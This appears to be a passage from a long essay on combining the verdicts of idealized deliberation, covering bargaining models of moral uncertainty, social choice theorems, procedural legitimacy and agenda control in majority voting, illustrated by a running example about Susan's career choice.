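When an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, even a majority has a reason to compromise. Suppose Susan's 60 runs for full-time medicine and 40 for leaving become delegates, who score their favourite at 1, the other group's favourite at 0 and half-time work again at 0.8. Without a deal, the larger group can expect 0.6 and the smaller group 0.4, so both do better by voting for half-time work. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 would get their favourite without negotiating. If everyone scored half-time work at only 0.3, neither group would accept it. Each delegate compares options only on her own scale, so multiplying her scores by ten would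 give her no extra influence.

To keep an option with very little support from winning by luck, Bostrom and Ord have the delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know this. That stipulation is awkward for idealized deliberation, because a fully informed advisor would know how the votes are counted, and the 60 would then have no reason to compromise. A designer would have to hold a real lottery or keep the advisors ignorant of the rule.

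Even with the weights settled, the choice of rule can change the result. In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her confidence among four moral views.

| View | Confidence | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| Pigs matter but clams don't | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| All animals matter | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

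Kira orders the pork pie if she follows the view she finds most likely, but the linguine if she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, which has a 50 percent chance of being so. Newberry and Ord expect a parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They judged how the negotiations would go, since the rules are too incomplete to calculate the result. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion, quotes Bostrom as saying that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had not fully specified what this rules out.

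A participant in that discussion points out that bargaining fails when there is one decision and only two options. Suppose A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but slightly better according to another theory that is slightly more probable. The delegates have nothing to trade and no compromise to propose, so A wins. Negotiating over many decisions at once would help, because delegates could concede minor decisions in return for support on major ones.

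Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show how much the grouping of decisions can matter. They replace the debate with a formula, known as the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u₁ is the option's value according to the first view, d₁ is that view's value for the outcome if there is no agreement, and p₁ is the view's weight. In their example, Jenny has equal confidence in a utilitarian view and a common-sense view. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. The utilitarian view slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. The common-sense view strongly opposes killing the one and slightly favours helping the homeless.

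If Jenny takes the decisions separately, with the worst outcome as the fallback, the formula requires a coin toss for each. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, which run from −10 to 10, her plan then has an expected value of 0 under both views. If she takes the decisions together, she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, a plan worth 9 under both views. Considering every decision of a lifetime together would avoid such losses, but Newberry and Ord admit that nobody could carry out the calculation.

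The result also depends on the fallback, meaning what happens if the selves fail to agree. Suppose Susan's medical and artistic selves have equal weight, and each values a working week by the share of it spent on her favourite activity. If both would get nothing without a deal, the formula divides the week equally. If Susan would instead keep her present full-time medical job, the medical self has nothing to gain from a deal, and the week stays as it is.

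### Hostile minorities

Thomas Cederborg's objection to a random-dictator default applies to the imagined lottery. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a parliament with one delegate for each living person. A tiny group of fanatics sincerely wants everyone else to suffer as much as possible, but would accept a lesser punishment if it were much more likely.

Even one fanatic in a million could extract this concession. If the worst punishment is worth −1 billion to everybody else, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected value of −1,000, so they would rather accept a lesser punishment worth −100. Rarer fanatics would pose the same problem if a powerful enough AI could devise a correspondingly worse punishment. On Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted this as more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

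Cederborg notes that without the lottery, any united majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposes instead that the AI ignore preferences about a particular person unless they express concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting them. This removes the fanatics' threat, but it could also exclude ordinary complaints, such as wanting a neighbour to stop playing the drums at night. Someone would therefore have to define which preferences are "about" another person.

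The same problem could arise among one person's selves. If a single version of Susan truly wanted the others to suffer, they might make large concessions to her.

### Which rules are consistent

Adler asks which rules could combine the conflicting rankings of idealized advisors into one ranking of how morally good the options are. He requires a rule to rank one option as better than another if all the advisors prefer it, and as at least as good if they all rank it at least as high. The rule must count every advisor equally and compare two options only by how the advisors rank those two. It must work for every possible combination of rankings, and its results must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It may leave some pairs of options unranked.

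Adler proves that with three or more options, only one rule meets all these conditions. Under that rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every advisor ranks it at least as high. So a theorist who accepts the conditions has to require unanimity, even if caution was not the aim.

An example shows why a lower threshold fails. Of ten advisors, six rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Eight put A above B, and eight put B above C, but only six put A above C. With an 80 percent threshold, A is better than B and B is better than C, yet A isn't better than C.

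Majority voting can still work if the advisors disagree only in limited ways, such as when an odd number of advisors all place the options on a single line and prefer those closer to their own favourite. But Adler also thinks the same pattern of rankings should give the same result whatever the options are. If some questions allow every kind of disagreement, this requirement means the unanimity rule must again apply to all questions with three or more options.

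A theorist who finds unanimity too restrictive could let the comparison of two options depend on other options, or use scores as well as rankings. Adler doubts that the scores would measure anything. People commonly say that one policy is morally better than another, but it would be odd to say that a policy gives one advisor more "moral satisfaction" than it gives her colleague.

With scores, an option that has no chance of being chosen can also change the result. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah awards grants and has to combine two views about whose welfare matters.

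| Application | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah rescales each view's scores to run from 0 to 1 and gives the views equal weight. If the rat experiments are not among the applications, cash and leaflets each average 0.5 and disease eradication wins with 0.7. If they are added, the first view's scores for the other applications bunch together near the top of the scale, and cash wins with 0.93 against 0.91 for disease eradication. This happens even though disease eradication scores clearly above the rat experiments on both views. Rescaling therefore makes the result depend on which bad options happen to be on the list.

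### Counting variants

Near-copies of a specification can change the result under a simple majority vote, as they can under an 80 percent threshold. Suppose two specifications favour A and one favours B, so A wins two votes to one. The designer then splits the specification that favours B into three minor variants, in which discussions last 60, 61 and 62 minutes. If all three still favour B and every specification has one vote, B wins three to two, even though nobody has found a new reason to prefer it.

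Splitting a view into versions can also reduce its influence. Newberry and Ord describe someone who is 90 percent confident in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10 percent confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 percent, so if she follows the most likely theory, she will act as an egoist.

A parliament avoids both results by dividing the delegates among the variants. Each of the three variants that favour B gets a third of a vote, so A again wins by two to one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same property, which they call clone independence. Splitting a view with weight 1/3 into three identical copies with weight 1/9 each changes nothing, because x^(1/9) · x^(1/9) · x^(1/9) = x^(1/3).

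The designer still has to decide which specifications are variants of each other. Suppose there are five.

| Specification | Reading list | Participants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Philosophy | Doctors | A |
| 2 | Memoirs | Doctors | A |
| 3 | Economics | Artists | B |
| 4 | Economics, 60-minute sessions | Teachers | B |
| 5 | Economics, 61-minute sessions | Teachers | B |

If a designer gives each reading list one vote, A wins by two to one, because results from the philosophy and memoir lists favour A and those from the economics list favour B. Another designer gives each group of participants one vote, and B wins by two to one because artists and teachers favour it and only doctors favour A. Both designers have corrected for the trivial difference between 60 and 61 minutes, but they disagree about whether reading lists or participants matter more, and the formula can't determine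 which matters more.

### What statisticians report instead of an average

Statisticians face the same problem when there are several defensible ways to analyse the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczél, Szászi and colleagues (2026) took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and chose one claim from each. For each claim, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data. They were given the same question but could choose their own methods. According to the Max Planck Institute's announcement, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

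Aczél, Szászi and colleagues report that only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance. An estimate can fall outside the tolerance and still support the same conclusion, so the other 66 percent didn't necessarily contradict the original. But the low rate of agreement shows that one competent analysis can be a poor guide to the size of an effect.

Counting analysts is also a way of choosing weights. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes a study with many analysts as weighting each method by how often analysts use it. A method's popularity may reflect its merits, but it may also reflect local habits. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another such study, the only two analysts who used one particular statistical model worked at the same institute.

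In a multiverse analysis, one team runs all the reasonable combinations of choices itself. *Visualizing vastness* explains that the team then compares its preferred estimate with the full range of results. For example, *Stress contagion in school*, which examines social influence on pupils' stress, uses 9,240 statistical models. Such studies report the range and median of the estimates, and what share are positive, negative or statistically significant. Some also report a robustness ratio,

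average estimate / √(sampling error² + spread between models²),

with values above 2 counting as robust by a rule of thumb. If the average estimate is 6 and the sampling error is 2, the result looks strong, at three times the error. If the estimates also have a spread of 4 between models, the ratio is 6/√20, or about 1.3.

The same approach can be useful for deliberation. Suppose a designer tries 625 specifications. Of these, 500 produce the verdict that Susan should stay in medicine, and 125 that she should leave. All 125 use the same reading list, a pattern that an average would hide. The designer can then examine that list for errors or omissions.

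But a multiverse analysis doesn't avoid the problem of variants. Adding near-copies of a specification changes the median and the shares. It hardly affects the range, but a single bad specification can stretch the range. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that the method assumes every analysis is correct, so someone has to exclude the bad ones first. Even the available data can affect the weights. If a team tries every model with and without each optional control variable, one more variable doubles the number of models, so types of model with more available controls count for more, whether or not they are better.

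### Choosing the weights by another deliberation

A designer might let the participants choose the weights, but they could disagree in many ways. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines some people wanting equal weight for everyone now alive, for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, or for everyone who has ever lived. Other imagined participants want to include future generations or to weight people by their present influence. Arbital's page defends giving equal weight to everyone now alive as a simple and obvious choice, but the commenter thinks no option stands out enough to settle the disagreement. A second deliberation could choose among the options, but it would also need weights, as would any further deliberation used to set them.

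This regress doesn't always prevent an answer. Suppose specification X assigns a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to specification Y, while Y assigns 0.4 to X and 0.6 to itself. If they start with equal weights, the average weight assigned to X is 0.6. Averaging again with the new weights gives 0.64, then 0.656, and the figure approaches two thirds whatever the starting weights.

But the procedure rewards dogmatism. If Y recommends giving itself all the weight, X loses a fifth of its remaining weight in every round until almost nothing is left. If X also recommends giving itself all the weight, the weights never change, so the final weights are the ones someone chose at the start. Averaging the recommendations is also a design choice.

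One reply is that the parties can agree to reject some rules without agreeing on the best one. Adler finds it hard to see how a theorist who bases moral facts on advisors' preferences could let a rule rank an option above one that every advisor prefers to it. Ruling this out excludes Jenny's two coin tosses, since both of her views rank a plan worth 9 above one worth 0. The parties also have reason to reject a rule that gives every minor variant a full vote. Supporters of B gain when only they split their specification, but supporters of A could do the same, and the result would then depend on which side listed more variants.

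Many rules pass this test, because a rule that favours one party will usually have that party's support. When Susan's medical and artistic selves divide her week, every division from all medicine to all art passes, since any change makes one of them worse off. The fanatics in Cederborg's parliament would likewise defend the lottery that gives them power.

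## The view that a fair or chosen procedure binds anyway

Ruling out the worst ways of combining the views of Susan's medical and artistic selves still leaves many acceptable ways to divide her week. In an election, too, a different voting system might have produced a different winner, yet the losers usually accept that the winner may govern. Some theorists think a verdict can likewise bind people even though it could have been different. Some say it binds because the process was fair or well reasoned, and others say it binds a person because she chose the procedure herself.

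### Fair bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) compares several kinds of procedure. When people want to share a cake equally, they know in advance that equal slices are the just result, and they can get it by making the person who cuts take the last slice. A criminal trial also has a standard independent of the procedure, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, but no form of trial always reaches the right verdict. Gambling has no such standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the money each holds at the end is fairly theirs, whatever the amounts. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

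Conflicting verdicts show that something went wrong if idealized deliberation is like a trial, which has a correct outcome independent of the procedure. But if deliberation is like gambling, they are no more troubling than different winners on two evenings of cards. The gambling comparison suits a constitutive theorist, who already denies that there is a standard independent of the procedure.

But the result binds only if people actually make the bets. If Susan would have won fifty dollars in a game that never took place, nobody owes her the money. Rawls makes this point himself, arguing that almost any distribution of money could have resulted from some series of fair bets, so a theory that accepted every possible result would permit far too much. Idealized deliberation is hypothetical, so usually nobody has carried out the procedure. An AI that really simulates the deliberation comes closer,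 though the simulated Susan, rather than the real one, has then taken part.

Rawls also relies on a hypothetical agreement, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. But he tries to show which principles they would have good reason to choose. A theorist can work out the result of a hypothetical procedure without running it if only one result is possible, but there is no single result to work out if Susan's deliberation could end in several ways.

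The starting positions matter too. Rawls considers a free market in which anyone with the ability may compete for any job. The result depends on the wealth and talents people start with, so someone who accepts it as just must also accept how people came to have them. Rawls objects that both depend heavily on luck. Someone who wants to correct for the luck of being born rich should also be bothered by the luck of being born talented, because the two seem equally arbitrary.

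A designer who shuffles Susan's essays because their order is arbitrary faces similar pressure to correct her starting views, since chance shaped those too, through her family and the books she happened to read. But a designer who removed every effect of chance on those views would no longer be finding out what Susan values. The designer therefore has to leave some effects of chance in place, and fairness alone does not determine which ones.

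Fairness also can't explain why anyone should deliberate, since a coin toss is just as fair. The philosopher David Estlund thinks a theory of democracy should also include some claim about democracy's capacity to make good decisions, such as passing just laws. A designer who makes a similar claim about deliberation needs a standard for good verdicts, and so treats the verdict at least partly as evidence.

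### Justifying a choice when no option is best

Patty and Penn (2014), in *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, ask for reasons as well as fair rules. They begin with two cases in which the US Supreme Court considered electoral districts drawn to disadvantage a political party. The justices and plaintiffs proposed at least six standards, including that districts be compact and that a majority of votes be able to win a majority of seats. In 2004 the whole court agreed that severe manipulation of districts is incompatible with democratic principles, but the leading opinion held that courts had no usable standard for deciding when it had happened.

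Patty and Penn accept that there may be no best districting plan when the goals conflict, but they argue that a decision can still be legitimate if the government can justify the trade-off it made. The final choice must be consistent with the principle behind it, so good motives alone are not enough. In *The Possible Dream*, a review of their book, Nou sets out what a justification needs. Each step must fit the principle, later steps must follow from earlier ones, and the justification must explain why it leaves out other options.

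Suppose the principle is majority preference among Susan's idealized selves. Majorities prefer medicine to teaching, teaching to painting, and painting to medicine, and every self prefers all three to gambling away her savings. The selves could first consider teaching and then replace it with medicine, which a majority prefers. If someone asks why they left out painting, which a majority prefers to medicine, they can answer that painting loses to teaching. They could not defend gambling this way, because it loses to everything and so gives them no reason to leave anything else out.

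According to Patty and Penn, some option can always be justified, though not every option can. In the example, the selves could justify teaching or painting as well as medicine. So a justified verdict needn't be the only one possible. This is Patty and Penn's answer to the political scientist William Riker, who thought that results like this one undermined the authority of majority decisions. For Susan, their account would exclude gambling and let her inspect the reasoning behind the advice, but it would not determine which career she should choose.

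Nou points out that Patty and Penn take the principle as given. One specification could use majority preference and another could give extra weight to strong feelings, so they could lead to different verdicts, each with a complete justification. The reasons also have to be the ones that led to the decision. US courts uphold some laws if they can imagine a rationale for them, but Patty and Penn's account fits better with the stricter test, which requires the government to defend its choice publicly. Susan should likewise be wary of an advisor who reaches a verdict first and looks for reasons afterwards.

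### What a fair result can settle

Suppose Susan and her brother have inherited money they must spend together. She wants to give it to a hospital, and he wants to give it to an art museum. They agree to toss a coin, and the hospital wins. Her brother now has a reason to sign the cheque, but he has no reason to think the hospital is the better cause or to care less about art.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a similar distinction in Rawls's later work, where legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so a political institution can be legitimate but unjust. In the same way, Susan's brother can accept the result as binding and still call it a mistake.

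If Susan tosses a coin to decide whether to value medicine or art, she has no rival who would be wronged if she ignored a disappointing result. A defender of the lottery could reply that her future selves are rivals, and that a fair rule would stop them from undoing each other's work. This is a good reason to stick to a plan for several years, but she could practise medicine throughout that time and still love painting more. Fair procedures therefore seem better suited to deciding what an AI should do for many people than to deciding what is good for one of them.

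When many people are involved, they may also disagree about which procedure is fair. Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes counting the people who favour any procedure that leads to a given option, and choosing the option with the highest count. Suppose 40 people in 100 favour majority voting, which would lead to the hospital. Another 35 want to count strength of preference and 25 want to allow vetoes, and both procedures would lead to the museum. Under Dietrich's rule the group chooses the museum, by 60 to 40, even though majority voting is the most popular single procedure. The group doesn't have to agree on a procedure before using this rule, but it does have to accept the rule itself, and the 40 who favour majority voting could ask why they should.

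### Carlsmith's advisers

Carlsmith's objections to idealization lead him to a view he compares to existentialism. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, he distinguishes between passive and active attitudes to value. People are passive if they treat their values as something to discover and conform to. Realists about value do this openly, and Carlsmith thinks many subjectivists do it too, except that they try to conform to an ideal self instead of objective facts.

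Carlsmith illustrates the problem with the view that a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. If Susan becomes fully informed and asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do, so she has to predict her own choice. But she is trying to choose what she should do, so she is back at her original question. She can escape the circle by simply deciding, and on this view her decision will be right, but the view doesn't help her make it. Carlsmith concludes that some choices have to create a standard because there is none for them to conform to. He thinks people face such choices throughout reflection as well as at the end.

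Hypothetical selves can still give advice. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay history with changes. It sees other people's lives vividly but is not much cleverer than he is, which is partly why he trusts it. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, invite other people in, create new minds and build a civilization, which eventually reports what it values. If he treats that report as the definition of what is good for him, the earlier problems return, because slightly different ghosts might build very different civilizations. If he treats the ghosts as advisers, their disagreement matters less. He can defer to them at first, then less as they become harder to understand. By the end, deciding whether they have gone wrong is more like making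 a choice than discovering a fact.

Carlsmith thinks a person could reject their ideal self even if every procedure led to the same one. A friend of his worried that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith says the friend would not have to obey it.

This view makes variation between ideal selves much less threatening, but it also means a verdict has only the authority a person chooses to give it. Carlsmith admits he has no complete account of how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary, but he distinguishes it from picking between two identical bales of hay, because the person choosing is not indifferent. Susan does not seem indifferent about her career, but people can care intensely about a choice and still make it badly.

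### Choosing in a bad mood

Carlsmith's worry that the weather or breakfast could influence a person's choice of procedure applies here too. If the verdict has authority because Susan chose the procedure, then which verdict binds her may depend on whether the morning she chose was gloomy.

Susan could choose again on several days and trust only a procedure that she keeps choosing. This would remove the influence of passing moods, though not of lasting ones such as depression, and she would still have to decide how many days to allow. Another reply is that a commitment can matter even if it began by chance. Someone may meet a future spouse only because a train was late, and the marriage is no less binding for that. But each spouse can hold the other to a promise. If Susan made a commitment only to herself, she can release herself from it, so it binds her only as long as she stands by it.

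### When deferring can be a loss

Lukas Gloor takes a middle position in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if all the facts about her don't determine a single correct account of what she values. This might happen because reflection leaves her undecided, or because small changes in the set-up lead her to different but equally confident conclusions. Values can be under-defined to different degrees, often harmlessly, and someone who understands this possibility may reasonably accept it. Gloor is more concerned about people who leave their values open only because they assume that reflection will reveal a single answer.

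Gloor's favourite setting for reflection is a comfortable house by a lake in a forest, with a superintelligent AI adviser. Visitors can run experiments on simulated copies of themselves to learn, for example, how their values would change if they read the same philosophers in a different order. But each visitor has to decide whether to bring friends, whose approval might influence the result, and whether to trust a copy with an enhanced mind. The peaceful setting could also distort reflection, because nobody there is poor or in danger, and a visitor may therefore be less likely to build her life around an urgent cause.

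Gloor asks why someone qualified to make all these decisions about the set-up isn't also qualified to form some moral convictions beforehand. Most people have thought more about whether to help others than about how to design experiments on copies of themselves. Deferring to the procedure is no more neutral than forming a conviction, because it is already a choice to trust the procedure over one's own moral judgment.

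One argument for deferring to the procedure anyway is that it can't do any harm. If all good procedures lead to the same values, a person who refuses to reflect misses them, and if the procedures lead to different values, no result is better than another. Gloor replies that this holds only for people without firm convictions, and compares moral views to mountains partly hidden by fog. Someone who sees only fog has every reason to look further. But someone who sees several mountains clearly and has already committed herself to one loses something if she ends up on another. She can keep that commitment while accepting that other careful people would reasonably choose differently.

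Suppose Susan thinks there is a 20 percent chance that reflection would correct a real mistake, and she values that correction at 10. Otherwise, reflection would move her to a different but equally defensible view. If she has no convictions, she loses nothing by moving, and deferring is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she values keeping her present commitment at 5, deferring is worth 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.

But people with terrible convictions can make the same calculation. A committed slaveholder would also have counted losing his convictions as a drawback. Gloor recognises that many intelligent people in the past failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, and so recommends that almost everyone stay at least somewhat open-minded. One sign that a person is ready to form convictions is that she can explain rival views well enough to pass for someone who holds them. This test would exclude some dogmatists,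 but might not exclude a well-read slaveholder.

A commenter on Gloor's post objects that forming moral convictions may be unsafe while people are so confused about consciousness and might later become intelligent enough to find better arguments. The commenter also asks what, other than a dangerous refusal to listen, would prevent a persuasive argument from changing a conviction. Gloor answers that a conviction requires only great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and allows for rare changes through a process one endorses.

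Gloor agrees that questions about consciousness can wait. But people have to decide now how much of their lives to devote to helping others, and Gloor doubts that future discoveries would make that decision much easier. If Susan is sure that she wants to help others but unsure how to compare medicine with teaching, she could keep her commitment to helping and treat the result of reflection as advice on the comparison.

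## Whether the order of voting decides the result

Suppose Susan does ask for advice, and three of her idealized selves finish deliberating without agreeing. They decide to vote between two careers first, and then between the winner and the third.

| Self | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicine | Teaching | Painting |
| B | Teaching | Painting | Medicine |
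| C | Painting | Medicine | Teaching |

These rankings again produce a voting cycle, in which medicine beats teaching, teaching beats painting and painting beats medicine, each by two votes to one. No option beats both of the others, even though each self's ranking is consistent.

The agenda, meaning the order in which options come to a vote, therefore decides the result. If teaching faces painting first, teaching wins that vote and then loses to medicine. Likewise, teaching wins overall if medicine faces painting first, and painting wins overall if medicine faces teaching first. Someone who knows the rankings can make any career win by keeping it until last. If a designer picks the agenda at random for each run, two runs will agree only a third of the time, even though none of the selves has changed her mind.

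Suppose the selves think ahead and know that the winner of teaching against painting will face medicine. Medicine would beat teaching but lose to painting, so a vote for teaching in the first round is in effect a vote for medicine. B likes medicine least, so she should vote for painting even though she prefers teaching. Painting then wins both rounds. Whoever sets the agenda can still get any result, but each result now requires a different agenda than it did when the selves didn't think ahead.

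Cycles like this would be uncommon if rankings were random. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these, or about 6 percent, produce a cycle. Cycles are much more likely when there are many options that differ in several ways.

### Options that differ in more than one way

Political scientists often represent options as points in a space. A point on a plane might stand for a budget, with hospital spending on one axis and school spending on the other. In the simplest version, each voter has a favourite point and always prefers whichever of two options is closer to it.

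Charles Plott found in 1967 that one option can beat all the others only if the voters' positions are arranged in a special way. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains the condition for an odd number of voters who all have different favourite points. An option is unbeaten only if it is one voter's favourite and the other voters can be paired so that each pair's favourites lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides. For example, one voter's favourite might lie at the centre of a map and the other four due north, south, east and west. The centre then wins every vote. But if the northern voter's favourite moves slightly to the east, some other point will beat the centre.

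McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when there is no such winner and voters prefer options closer to their own ideal point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are changing a budget. Ann wants no change, Ben wants 10 million more for hospitals, and Cara wants 10 million more for schools. The current proposal adds 3 million to each. A chair who wants to cut hospital funding by 13 million can achieve this by putting forward four new proposals in turn. The last three columns of the table show how far each proposal is from each member's favourite.

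| Proposal | Hospitals | Schools | In favour | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +3 | +3 | – | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | +6 | +6 | Ben, Cara | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | +6 | −5 | Ann, Ben | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| 3 | +14 | +3 | Ben, Cara | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 |
| 4 | −13 | +3 | Ann, Cara | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 |

All three members like the final budget less than the one they started with. In every vote, the two supporters get at most 1.4 closer to what they want, while the third member ends up at least 4 further away. Majority voting does not account for the size of gains and losses, so small gains for different majorities can add up to a large loss for everyone.

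The chair can find these proposals by drawing a line through two members' favourite points and reflecting the current proposal across it. The line through Ben's and Cara's favourites contains every budget that adds 10 million in total. Reflecting (3, 3) across this line gives (7, 7), which is as far from each of their favourites as (3, 3) is. Any point between the two, such as (6, 6), is closer to both favourites than (3, 3) is. Unless Plott's condition holds, every option loses to some option further from the centre. The chair can therefore keep moving outwards until the current proposal is so extreme that the option the chair wants will beat it.

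*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to preferences that don't depend on distance. The extended result requires only that preferences vary continuously and that no two voters have the same preferences within any region, however small.

Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, asked how many dimensions instability requires when preferences are smooth.

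| Result, for almost all sets of preferences | Odd number of voters | Even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| No option is unbeaten | 2 or more dimensions | 3 or more |
| Cycles come arbitrarily close to every point | 3 or more | 4 or more |
| Majority votes can link any two points | 4 or more | 5 or more |

With one dimension fewer than the last row requires, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and majority votes can link any two points within the same region. Schofield's conditions are stricter than McKelvey's, probably because he was interested in gradual change. Miller notes that McKelvey's path has to jump across the space, as the committee does when it goes from adding 14 million to cutting 13 million. A continuous path on a plane stays roughly among the options that can't be improved for one voter without making another worse off.

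According to *Generic Core-Emptiness in Spatial Models of Voting* (Greinecker 2009), the first general results of this kind were wrong, and Jeffrey Banks gave the first rigorous theorem in 1995. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari 1997) later gave the correct dimensions for rules that require larger majorities. Neither correction affects the budget example, which readers can check by measuring the distances.

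### How far the chair can go

McKelvey's theorem doesn't limit how many votes the chair may need. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, estimate that number using a circle called the yolk. A median line is any line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. It marks the middle of the group, and its radius measures how far the group is from satisfying Plott's condition. In the budget example, the yolk's centre is at about (2.9, 2.9) and its radius is also about 2.9.

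One vote can't move the result outwards by more than twice the yolk's radius. For Ann, Ben and Cara that is about 5.9, so a chair who wanted a result at a distance of 100 from the centre would need at least 18 votes. In a larger committee whose yolk had a radius of 0.3, the chair would need at least 167. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk usually to be small compared with the spread of opinion, especially in larger groups. Moving towards the centre is much easier, since the chair can always reach a more central option in one or two votes.

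A rule against large changes would make extreme results even harder to reach. In an example with a yolk of radius 1, Feld and colleagues require each proposal to be within 6 of the current option. A single vote can then move the result outwards by 2 when the current option is 2 from the centre, but by only 0.2 when it is 30 from the centre.

The chair also loses power if members know the whole agenda in advance and think ahead. The chair then can't obtain any option that the starting point covers. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. Every member prefers the original budget to the 13 million cut, so the original budget covers the cut, and a chair who had to announce all four proposals in advance would fail to get the cut passed.

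The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. Each of them beats every option outside itself directly or beats another option that does. Miller reports that the set lies within four yolk radii of the centre, and that several kinds of voting and electoral competition lead to results inside the set. But this doesn't help Susan choose a career, because no career in her three-way cycle covers another.

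Members could also refuse to switch to a new option for a small gain. Tovey (1992) proved that cycles can't extend across the whole space if a new option has to be closer to a majority of voters by more than twice the yolk's radius. In the budget example, a new option would have to be 5.9 closer, and none of the chair's proposals comes near that.

### A flying club and some laboratory committees

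In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) studied agenda control in a flying club they both belonged to. The club had to choose the size and makeup of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

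Plott and Levine also ran several series of laboratory experiments. The club's decision alone would be weak evidence, since the club met only once and nobody saw what it would have chosen under another agenda. An earlier version of the study, Levine and Plott's *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), treats an agenda as a way of grouping options for adoption or elimination. It cites the club's decision and the experiments as evidence that the agenda's influence is large, and systematic enough to model mathematically. Plott and Levine concluded that, in some circumstances, a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they didn't yet know how wide that range of circumstances was.

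An agenda that groups options can change the result even when preferences contain no cycle and one option would win every two-way vote. Suppose a club has nine members. Four want small aircraft and three want large aircraft, and all seven rank a mixed fleet second. The other two want a mixed fleet and would otherwise choose small aircraft. The mixed fleet would beat small aircraft by 5 votes to 4 and large aircraft by 6 to 3. But suppose the chair first asks whether to have a single kind of aircraft or a mixture, and everyone votes for the side that includes their favourite. A single kind wins by 7 to 2, and small aircraft then beat large ones by 6 to 3. If the chair instead asks first whether the fleet should include any large aircraft, the answer is yes by 5 to 4, and the mixed fleet wins the next vote.

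Fiorina and Plott, in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested several theories on laboratory committees whose members had relatively fixed preferences. When there was an unbeaten option, it was consistently the best predictor of the committee's choice. When there wasn't, the results still clustered more than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. Feld and Grofman note that theory seems to predict frequent cycles, but studies of actual group decisions find very few. Some cycles may go unnoticed, however. If Susan's selves compare teaching with painting and then teaching with medicine, they never find out that painting would have beaten medicine.

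Voting order can also matter because people trade favours. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports an experiment in which committees voted on a known series of proposals. Members formed vote-trading coalitions that favoured the early proposals, even when a chair had chosen the order out of self-interest. The members of Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament of idealized selves are supposed to trade votes, so voting order might affect them similarly.

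### Preferences and rules that prevent cycles

Cycles can't occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Suppose five of Susan's selves want her to spend 10, 30, 40, 70 and 90 percent of her working time on medicine. The median, 40 percent, beats any lower figure because the selves at 40, 70 and 90 vote for it, and any higher figure because those at 10, 30 and 40 do. So if 40 percent is among the options, it will win a series of two-way votes in any order. The economist Duncan Black proved the general result, known as the median voter theorem, in 1948.

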